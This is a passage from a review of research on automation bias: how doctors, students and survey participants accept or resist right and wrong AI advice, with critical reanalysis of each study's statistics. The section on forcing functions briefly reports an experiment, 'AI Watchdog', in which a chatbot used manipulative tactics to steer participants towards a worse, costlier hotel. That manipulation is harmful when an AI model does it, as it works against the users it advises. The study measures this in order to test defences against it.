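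In practice, the most dangerous error is often a missing warning. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the median radiologist detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The space capsule students, by contrast, often opened the right readings but failed to take them in.

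Dratsch suggested remedies in a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment tested none of these.

### The same advice from a human or an AI

Doctors also get bad advice from people, so the mammography result might have little to do with AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this by giving doctors the same advice under different labels. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each saw eight chest X-rays with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but half the participants read that the suggestions came from an AI and the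 other half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

Each participant received six accurate suggestions and two inaccurate ones. The researchers chose at random which two were inaccurate, so any X-ray could come with either kind of advice. This avoids a problem in many experiments of this type, where the cases with wrong advice are also the harder ones.

Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. For the other doctors, the label made no significant difference to either ratings or diagnoses. The accuracy of the advice did affect both groups.

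Radiologists were also better at judging the quality of the advice. Their quality ratings fell by 1.0 point when the advice was inaccurate, compared with 0.4 for the other doctors. 28% of the radiologists correctly diagnosed both cases with misleading advice, compared with 17% of the others, so experience seems to offer some protection.

Yet radiologists lost about as many percentage points of accuracy to bad advice as the other doctors did. Everyone had exactly two misleading cases, so the published shares imply that radiologists diagnosed about 50% of them correctly and the other doctors about 38%. Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. These are apparently percentage points, which would put radiologists at about 90% with accurate advice and the others at about 75%.

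The experts were harmed no less than the less experienced group, though the size of the difference depends partly on the scale. The experts' accuracy fell from 90% to 50%, a drop of 40 percentage points that multiplied their error rate by five. The less experienced group's accuracy fell from 75% to 38%, a drop of 37 points that multiplied its error rate by about two and a half.

Gaube and colleagues also looked for individual doctors who were unusually easy to mislead. They classified doctors as susceptible if they got both misleading cases wrong, as 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors did. No characteristic they measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who would be susceptible. Chance may explain this, because two cases per doctor are too few to distinguish susceptibility from bad luck. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of solving each misleading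 case, we would expect 25% to fail both and 25% to solve both, which is close to the 28% who failed both and the 28% who solved both in the study.

Specific knowledge of a task may matter more than general experience. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lung, areas where X-ray readers are known to miss abnormalities. A doctor who knows about these blind spots has a reason to check them even when the advice points elsewhere.

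### Ear infections, with and without the aid

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) measured how well doctors diagnosed on their own, which the two experiments on X-ray images did not. In Sweden, 181 primary care doctors and 78 medical students looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with invented probabilities that they believed came from an AI. These probabilities favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for 3.

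Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Copying the aid would have given 86%, so even the most experienced doctors, who reached 80%, would have done better by deferring to it every time. The table shows accuracy before and after people saw the aid's suggestion:

| Clinical experience | Aid correct | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
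| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

In the study by Hedman and colleagues, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 points when the aid was wrong, the largest drop of any group. This contradicts the paper's statement that these doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

The claim seems to rest on a ratio that Hedman and colleagues call automation bias, which is the number of times people gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion, divided by the number of times they kept it. Hedman and colleagues treat only values above 1 as evidence that the aid misled people. The ratio was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors. But a ratio of 0.9 means that these doctors still gave up a right answer about 47% of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion, compared with about 58% for students. Experience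 seems to have helped somewhat, though the figure for the senior group comes from only 34 people and three photographs.

The experienced doctors were also better at accepting good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the aid was right, they switched to the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 48% for students. Schemmer and colleagues call this rate relative AI reliance, and they call the rate of keeping a right answer when the aid is wrong relative self-reliance. The two rates add up to roughly 112% for the experienced doctors and 89% for the students. Someone who switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong would score 100%, so the experienced doctors had some sense of when to change their minds and the students apparently had none.

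These figures make people look less discerning than they would on cases of equal difficulty, because the three photographs with wrong suggestions were harder than the others even without the aid (41% correct, against 67%). People also answered inconsistently, changing about 9% of the right answers that the aid had just confirmed (284 of 3,132), so some of the right answers they gave up after a wrong suggestion might have changed anyway.

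### An autism experiment too small for its conclusion

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), gives the opposite picture of experts, as people who resist bad advice but also ignore good advice. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, each read four real case records and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, they were helped by software that underlines relevant behaviours, matches them to diagnostic criteria and suggests a diagnosis.

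When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. When it was correct, trainees were right 69% of the time and trained clinicians 56%. Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction (*p* = 0.031) and conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but leads clinicians to rely too much on their own interpretation of a case.

The percentages are based on very small counts. When the suggestions were wrong, the trainees got none of their four decisions right, while the trained clinicians got four of six right. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a *p*-value of about 0.08 for that difference. The evidence that the trained clinicians neglected good advice is weaker still, since they got 9 of 16 decisions right and the trainees got 11 of 16.

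One of the two cases with a wrong suggestion also contained a mistake. The researchers had forgotten to remove a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested that he or she did not. Two of the trained clinicians' four successes came from this case, so they may just have read the record more carefully. (Half of the trained clinicians who had the software's wrong suggestion for this child still got it wrong, which is perhaps the more worrying result.)

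### Advice from a language model

A suggested category for a mammogram gives a doctor little to read, but a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. A randomised trial in Pakistan tested how such arguments affect doctors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

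Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual references. Half the doctors got the model's original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

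Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with a correct leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages understate the harm done by a wrong recommendation, because half the second group's cases came with good ones. If the doctors did as well on those as the first group did, their average on the three cases with errors was about 62%, or 23 points below the first group's. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary of the trial for doctors, reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

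All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Flawed advice still affected them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The experiments with security professionals test the role of AI knowledge more directly. The trial also had no group without AI, so it compares flawed advice with good advice, as Dratsch and Gaube did.

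Doctors can also get too little from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine access to a language model, while others had only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference easily explained by chance (*p* = 0.60), although the model alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have rejected an answer that was better than their own. Others may never have asked the question that would have produced it, which reflects a lack of skill with the tool rather than a lack of trust in it.

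### What the wider literature adds

These experiments had conflicting results about how much experience helps. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI and found similar conflicts. Researchers examined expertise in 34 of the studies, more often than any other factor.

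| Outcome | Higher for experts | Similar or no clear relationship | Lower for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with the AI | 2 studies | 9 studies | 6 studies |
| Agreement with the AI | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful people found it | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The pattern is clearest in studies of attitudes, where experts usually thought less of the AI. Experts also agreed with the AI less often in half of the studies of behaviour. Neither result shows whether experts rely on AI more appropriately. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies reporting that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

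The nine studies in the middle of the first row are hard to interpret, because a similar effect on experts and non-experts can mean that both groups gained or that neither did. They include Goh's trial and a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues of AI assistance for diagnosing chest X-rays, which examined whether experience predicts which radiologists benefit. Jackson and colleagues place Yu's study in this group, but they also report that the AI did not improve the clinicians' diagnoses overall. In Yu's study, as in many others, performance dropped when the AI was wrong. An employer could not have used experience to pick the radiologists the AI would help.

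A count of studies also treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that none exists. The median study in the review had 86 participants. With two equal groups and one score per person, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 1.2 standard deviations. A study could therefore be counted as "similar" even if the AI helped junior doctors far more than senior ones. Jackson and colleagues excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, which removes some of the noisiest results and would rule out Dratsch's study of 27 radiologists.

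### Years, seniority and skill

Some studies in the review defined experts by years of practice, and others by level of training, such as medical student, resident or specialist. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) treats role, expertise, seniority and skill as separate parts of a user's profile. Each could change the effect of advice for a different reason.

Years of practice improve a skill only if the person has used it and learned from the results. Among Gaube's radiologists, more years of experience went with more accurate diagnoses (*p* = 0.003). There was no such link among the other doctors, probably because they had spent those years on work other than reading chest X-rays. In the Swedish experiment, students scored 64% and doctors with up to five years of experience scored 61%, perhaps because the students had recently finished a course on ears.

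Seniority may affect how readily clinicians overrule an AI, even when their skill is the same. A head of department may overrule it readily because she is used to overruling people or will have to answer for the decision. A trainee with equally good eyesight and knowledge might hesitate to contradict a system the hospital has bought. Self-confidence can also vary with seniority, and Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which more confident clinicians were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

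Measured skill is how often a person is right without help on the kind of case in question. It determines how many of their right answers wrong advice could change and how many of their mistakes good advice could correct. It is the most relevant of the three, but testing it takes time, and a short test can mislead.

Suppose a doctor's true accuracy is 75%, but she scores 65% on a first test of 20 cases because of bad luck. On the next 20 she will probably score about 75% even if the AI has no effect on her, and it will look as if the AI raised her score by ten percentage points. Doctors who were lucky the first time will seem to gain less or get worse. This is regression to the mean, and it makes weak performers seem to benefit most from almost any treatment. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot study of second-year medical students, found that students with the lowest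 initial scores gained the most from an AI chatbot. Some of that gain may be real, but researchers can be more confident if they measure skill on one set of cases, calculate the gain from another, and include a comparison group that gets no AI.

The same study found that students could not reliably tell whether the AI had helped or harmed them. So although people with low scores have a lot to gain from the AI's advice, they will not necessarily know which advice to accept.

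### Resisting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

A doctor who trusts her own judgement more will keep more of her first answers, both right and wrong. She can therefore look resistant to bad advice without being any better at recognising it. In an invented example, a senior and a junior doctor judge 100 images with the same aid, which is right on 85. Neither can tell when the aid is wrong. When their first answer differs from the aid's, the senior switches 40% of the time and the junior 80%.

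| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 80 | 60 |
| Only the aid is right | 15 | 30 |
| Only the doctor is right | 10 | 5 |
| Keeps her right answer against wrong advice | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Adopts right advice | 6 of 15 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Right with the aid | 82 | 80 |

Researchers who gave the senior doctor only wrong advice would conclude that experience protects her, while those who gave her only right advice would conclude that she is stubborn. Both would be measuring how willing she is to change her diagnosis. The junior is misled 80% of the time, yet the aid adds 20 points to her accuracy and only 2 to the senior's, because the junior makes many more mistakes that it can correct. This is one way a study can find that non-experts both follow bad advice more and benefit more from AI.

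Real experts may be more discerning than this one. A senior radiologist knows more ways to misread an image, so she may spot wrong advice without becoming more suspicious of right advice. The mammography experiment seems to fit this pattern. The very experienced group overrode correct suggestions about 18% of the time, compared with 20% for the inexperienced group, so general stubbornness does not explain why they did better with wrong ones. The senior doctors in the Swedish experiment also fit this pattern.

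In other studies, clinicians held on to wrong answers. Campagner and colleagues analysed four studies of specialists and trainees, covering 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions about MRI scans, electrocardiograms, X-rays and endoscopy. Their measure of self-anchoring compares the odds of keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right with the odds of switching to the AI's answer. It was 6.94 in the MRI study, so these clinicians ignored a right correction several times as often as they accepted it. The equivalent figure in the Swedish experiment was 0.94. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached as much as 81% in the four studies, but that includes cases where they agreed before the clinicians saw the AI's advice.

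The difference between 6.94 and 0.94 suggests that how firmly clinicians hold on to their answers depends on the task, the aid and the setting, and that no single description of experts will fit every combination. A hospital that wants to know whether its senior radiologists will catch an AI's mistakes would need to test them on the kinds of cases it sees, with both right and wrong advice.

It might also have to repeat the test. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI. The share that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. The study compared the periods before and after, so some other change may explain the drop. But if working with AI weakens unaided skill, a doctor who has spent ten years with an aid may be worse at catching its mistakes than today's doctors with ten years of practice.

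## Cognitive style: who checks the AI and who defers to it

Two doctors with the same training and skill may use an AI aid differently. One reads everything on the screen before deciding, while the other is relieved to have an answer and moves on. Psychologists call such habits cognitive styles and measure them mostly with questionnaires. Experimenters have tested whether scores on these questionnaires predict who looks at an AI's advice, who follows it when it is wrong, and who benefits from designs that make people stop and think.

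### Food facts and food myths

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, used the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire, which grew out of research by Irving Janis and Leon Mann on how people cope with the stress of deciding. They measured three patterns:

- Vigilance is a careful search through the options before deciding. A sample item is "I like to consider all of the alternatives."
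- Hypervigilance is a hurried, anxious way of deciding. A sample item is "I cannot think straight if I have to make a decision in a hurry."
- Buckpassing is leaving decisions to someone else. A sample item is "I prefer to leave decisions to others."

Each item scores 0, 1 or 2 points, depending on how true it is of the person. The maximum is 12 for vigilance and buckpassing and 10 for hypervigilance. (The questionnaire also covers procrastination, but testing that would have meant giving participants unlimited time.)

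The 810 participants were volunteers from 69 countries who had responded to the question "What is your decision-making style?" on a research website. They imagined preparing a leaflet for a children's health organisation and judged whether ten statements, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two", were facts or myths. They could answer at once, or click to see ChatGPT's verdict and click again for a short explanation. The researchers had prepared the verdicts in advance so that each participant would get six right and four wrong. The instructions warned that the AI might be wrong but did not say how often.

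Mei and colleagues registered nine predictions beforehand. The table shows the estimated effect of one extra point on each scale:

| | Vigilance | Hypervigilance | Buckpassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of looking at the verdict | ×1.02 (predicted higher, not supported) | ×1.00 (predicted higher, not supported) | ×1.06 (predicted higher, supported) |
| Time spent on an explanation | +0.53 s (predicted longer, supported) | +0.29 s (predicted shorter, not supported) | −0.40 s (predicted shorter, supported) |
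| Odds of reporting more reliance on the AI | ×0.98 (predicted lower, not supported) | ×0.97 (predicted higher, not supported) | ×1.09 (predicted higher, supported) |

The results supported all three predictions about buckpassing, one of the three about vigilance, and none about hypervigilance. None of the patterns predicted whether people opened an explanation, only how long they spent on it after opening it.

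The effects are small. People with high buckpassing scores looked at 33% of the verdicts and people with low scores at 25%, a difference of less than one verdict in ten statements. People who scored six points higher on buckpassing, about two standard deviations, spent on average 2.4 seconds less on an explanation, compared with an overall average of 14 seconds. Together, the three patterns accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in whether people looked at a verdict.

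Running nine tests also makes it more likely that at least one will succeed by chance. The strictest common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by nine, so a *p*-value must be below about 0.006. Judging by the published estimates, only the link between buckpassing and self-reported reliance would pass (*p* of about 0.002). The other three successful predictions have *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05. But if all nine predictions were false, we would expect an average of about 0.5 successes by chance. Four succeeded, so they are unlikely all to be flukes.

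Age and education complicate the link between buckpassing and looking at verdicts. Younger and less educated participants scored higher on buckpassing, and younger ones also looked at more verdicts. When Mei and colleagues allowed for these and other differences, the effect of buckpassing shrank slightly, from ×1.06 to ×1.05, and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06). Self-rated knowledge of nutrition mattered more. Compared with people who rated their knowledge above average, those who rated it average had about 1.8 times the odds of looking. A person's buckpassing score would have to rise from the bottom of the scale to the top to make as large a difference.

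### Overreliance or just different use

In their introduction, Mei and colleagues write that buckpassers question an AI less and are therefore more susceptible to misinformation. They acknowledge among the study's limitations that their data don't establish this. People can look at a verdict without following it, and the experiment did not record what they thought before they looked, so it can't show how often a buckpasser gave up a right answer for a wrong verdict.

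The accuracy results give little evidence of overreliance either. When the AI's verdict was wrong, high buckpassers were right 45% of the time and low buckpassers 49%, a difference that was not significant. These figures seem to include people who never looked at the verdict, since those who looked were right only 23% of the time. People who didn't look were right 57% of the time, but they may have been surer of the answer to begin with, so seeing the wrong verdict probably doesn't explain the whole 34-point gap.

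Some of the answers are also debatable. The researchers classified "The day should always start with breakfast" and a recommendation of two to three portions of dairy a day as facts. Both were among the nine statements for which participants saw a "wrong" verdict from the AI, so a participant who agreed with it that breakfast is optional was marked as mistaken.

Whether consulting the AI more often is a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. People who answered without looking at its advice were right about 73% of the time. The AI was right on only 60% of statements, so they had reason to ignore it, although they couldn't have known that figure. However, ChatGPT's original verdicts were right on 27 of the 30 statements in the pool, before the researchers reversed six to add more errors. Someone who always followed the original verdicts would have scored about 90%, so buckpassers' tendency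 to consult the AI more often would have helped them.

The shorter reading times are similarly ambiguous. The clock ran from the click on "Show me the AI's explanation" until the final answer, so it measured thinking as well as reading. Someone who spent less time may have been careless or may have quickly seen that the explanation was poor. When the verdict was reversed, the explanation gave arguments ChatGPT had written that people might use to defend the wrong answer, so reading it for longer would not necessarily help.

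After seeing a verdict, participants could click "Use the AI decision" to hand over the choice, but they hardly ever did, which is some evidence against deference. Mei and colleagues suspect that the layout was confusing or that people wanted to make the final choice themselves. The experiment therefore shows that buckpassers use an AI somewhat differently, but it doesn't settle whether they overrely on it.

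*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people's beliefs about generative AI were related to how often they asked for its advice, but their reliance on the advice was largely unrelated to their attitudes, habits or demographics. This is a good reason to distinguish asking for advice from following it. However, the participants gave their opinions of AI at the end of the study, so the task could have changed those opinions.

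### Making people stop and think

Mei's participants had to click to see any advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had tested that design in *To Trust or to Think* as a way to reduce overreliance. They call it a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, intuitive thinking and prompts analysis. Medicine has long used such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

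On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. The researchers compared three forcing functions:

- On demand: the AI's suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked to see them.
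- Update: the participant answered first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the answer.
- Wait: the participant saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

They also tested two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of which added the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. A sixth design had no AI. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them, as it does the two ordinary designs. It covers only the cases in which the AI picked the wrong ingredient:

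| When the AI was wrong | Ordinary designs | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of right answers. People who used them still did much worse on these cases than people with no AI.

Over all cases, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without. The averages imply that forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this five-point loss nearly cancelled a 19-point gain in the cases where it was wrong. With a more accurate AI, forcing functions could have lowered overall accuracy. Following this AI every time would have given 75% accuracy, which is higher than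 participants achieved with or without forcing functions.

It is also unclear whether people thought harder. In the on-demand design, someone who never clicked could not follow the AI's mistake, whether or not they had reasoned carefully. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests instead that forcing functions may have worked by making the task harder. But participants rated the task about equally difficult with forcing functions (2.84 out of 5) and with ordinary designs (2.86).

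### How much people disliked it

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average differences were modest. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64). With forcing functions, they also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant.

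The conclusion rests more on correlations. People who trusted and liked a system less did better when the AI was wrong. But someone who notices that an AI has mistaken one ingredient for another has a good reason to trust it less, whatever the design. The correlation could therefore mean that noticing errors lowered people's opinion of the AI, rather than that the annoying designs helped them notice errors.

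### People who enjoy thinking

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thought. A typical item, from a three-item version in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), is "I would prefer complex to simple problems." Buçinca and colleagues used four items and divided participants at the median score, to check whether forcing functions helped mainly those who already liked to think. The arrows in the table run from ordinary designs to forcing functions:

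| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose its wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| AI wrong: also chose the best replacement | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would like to use it often (out of 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions helped the high group more. The improvements in the first three rows were all significant in that group, while only the improvement in choosing the right ingredient was significant in the low group.

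An effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two effects don't differ significantly. In a rough test based on the published statistics, the difference between the groups' effects has a *p*-value of about 0.5 for overreliance and about 0.15 for finding both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Both groups improved by about the same amount at choosing the right ingredient. The study was also small for testing whether the effects differ between groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

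The table's first row shows that people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's mistakes more often than others did, with either kind of design. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) summarises earlier research as finding the reverse. The low group's lower rate does not mean that they were more sceptical, because when the AI was wrong, they chose some other wrong ingredient in nearly 40% of cases, compared with about 15% for the high group. People who misread the photograph in their own way count as not following the AI, even though they haven't caught its mistake. Judged by right answers, the two groups were equally poor at resisting wrong suggestions in the ordinary designs.

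### Newer tests

Larger experiments have found the more intuitive pattern. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known puzzle from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI that was sometimes wrong, and their accuracy fell to about 31% when it gave faulty advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

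Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". People surrendered more if they had a lower need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking), lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or higher trust in AI. These are correlations, and the traits may overlap. People who enjoy puzzles may reject a wrong answer because they can work out the right one. If so, learning to enjoy thinking might not help someone who is still bad at puzzles.

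Need for cognition seems less predictive of who uses an AI in the first place. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which compares how often people think they use AI with how often they do, optimism about AI predicted whether participants used it on a task, but need for cognition did not (*p* = 0.50).

The evidence on forcing functions has become less favourable. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people took advice from a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, for example to steer them towards a hotel that had worse ratings and cost more. A separate program warned some participants as the manipulation happened. Half of those warned could ignore the warning, while the other half had to write a reply to it, which was the forcing function.

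Participants without any help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. The plain warning significantly reduced this to 53.7%. With the warning that required a reply, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but nothing in the results suggests that it helped. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not counter biased advice from an AI.

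Both experiments differ from Buçinca's. Writing a reply in the middle of a conversation is a different task from answering before seeing a suggestion, and a chatbot that flatters and argues is harder to resist than a mislabelled photograph. Even so, the two experiments give reason not to assume that making people do more work will make them more careful.

### Explanations and a sense of control

Forcing functions try to get people to use explanations. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detailed explanation also makes people feel that a decision is less their own. They gave 557 students, mostly of business, ten workplace scenarios on topics such as hiring and budgets, each with an AI recommendation. Half the students also saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning, while the other half saw only a brief statement. After each scenario, the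 students rated their perceived autonomy on a five-point scale, using items such as "I would have control over the final outcome."

Students who saw the detailed reasoning reported slightly lower autonomy (3.73 compared with 3.84). The difference is 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.36, calculated from the published averages. The paper reports results for six of the ten scenarios. The difference was in the same direction in all six, but significant in only two. At the end, the groups rated their autonomy when working with AI almost identically (3.38 and 3.37), so any effect seems limited to the individual decisions.

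Margondai and colleagues emphasise personality. Detailed reasoning lowered perceived autonomy by 0.17 points among students low in openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and imagination, but raised it by 0.06 among those high in openness. It appeared to lower perceived autonomy more among extraverts (0.20 points) than among introverts (0.03).

The paper gives no significance tests for these interactions. The *p*-values calculated from its averages are about 0.03 for openness and 0.08 for extraversion. The researchers examined at least ten possible moderators, including all five major personality traits, gender, age and experience with AI. If none of them mattered, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look as strong as openness does. The increase of 0.06 among open students is well within the margin of error, so the claim that openness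 "reversed" the effect is too strong.

The experiment does not show whether anyone relied on the AI appropriately, because the students rated how each decision felt and the researchers did not vary the quality of the recommendation. Feeling slightly less autonomous might be harmless, or even accurate. If the AI supplies eight reasons for hiring someone and the student adds none, the decision is less the student's own.

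### Differences between people and differences between machines

A designer with a limited budget might wonder whether to study the users or improve the aid. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) gives a partial answer. It extended the researchers' earlier meta-analysis on robots, which had found that human characteristics hardly mattered, to automation in general. It drew 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16:

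| Factors related to | Average difference in trust, from comparisons | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| The human | 0.49 standard deviations | 0.16 |
| The automation | 0.53 standard deviations | 0.41 |

In the comparisons, human and automation factors had about the same effect. In the correlations, automation factors accounted for about 17% of the variation in trust, and human factors for only 3%. The comparisons and correlations may disagree because the size of a comparison depends on how different the experimenters made the conditions. Comparing an aid that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 55% of the time will produce a bigger difference than comparing 80% with 75%. The correlations are the better guide to cognitive style, because researchers can measure it but can't assign it. But the correlation of 0.16 for human factors is an average over every kind of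 human factor, and it concerns trust, not reliance.

Questionnaires may also understate or distort the influence of style. Mei's participants averaged 9.4 out of 12 on vigilance. Most of them described themselves as careful, so the scale couldn't separate them well. They answered ten of the 17 questions before judging the food statements and seven afterwards, when their use of the AI might have affected how they saw themselves. The buckpassing items cover leaving decisions to other people, and someone who does that may not be as willing to leave them to a chatbot. Participants also reported both their buckpassing and their reliance on the AI, so the link between the two could partly reflect a willingness to admit to relying on others.

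### Fitting the aid to the person

All three teams recommend aids that adapt to their users, but none tested one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing functions for people with a low need for cognition, who did not seem to mind them. Mei and colleagues suggest gentler ones for buckpassers, because deciding already makes them anxious. These recommendations conflict for someone who both dislikes thinking hard and avoids decisions.

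Tailoring can help only if different people do best with different designs. In Buçinca's experiment, both groups caught more mistakes with forcing functions, so by that measure everyone should get them. The openness result is the best candidate for tailoring, since detailed reasoning apparently helped one group and hurt the other. But if the estimates are accurate, giving detailed reasoning only to the third of students who were high in openness would raise average perceived autonomy by 0.02 points on a five-point scale, compared with giving everyone the brief version.

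To test tailoring properly, researchers would first measure participants' cognitive styles, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would get the design thought to suit their own style, another would get the design thought to suit the opposite style, and the third would get the single design that works best on average. Tailoring would have to outperform that single design. Participants would answer before seeing any advice, and some of the advice would be wrong.

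Designers could also adapt forcing functions to the decision instead of the person. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the AI's uncertainty to help identify the small fraction of decisions where forcing functions are likely to improve the outcome, and using them only there. If an AI is 98% sure about one meal and 55% sure about another, making the user wait 30 seconds before each wastes time on the first. But this approach would leave people unprotected when the AI is very confident and wrong.

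## National security: professional experience and knowledge of AI

Knowledge is more specific than cognitive style, which people bring to every decision. Someone can be an expert on a task, on AI, on both or on neither. The difference between the two kinds of expertise matters in the armed forces, where people who know aircraft or foreign politics well may know little about the AI aids they work with.

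Following a machine and overruling it can both be fatal. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

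### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects this kind of decision. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail.

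After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. They answered, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things about the recommendation:

- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The algorithm or analyst either "has undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained.
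- It was right or wrong.

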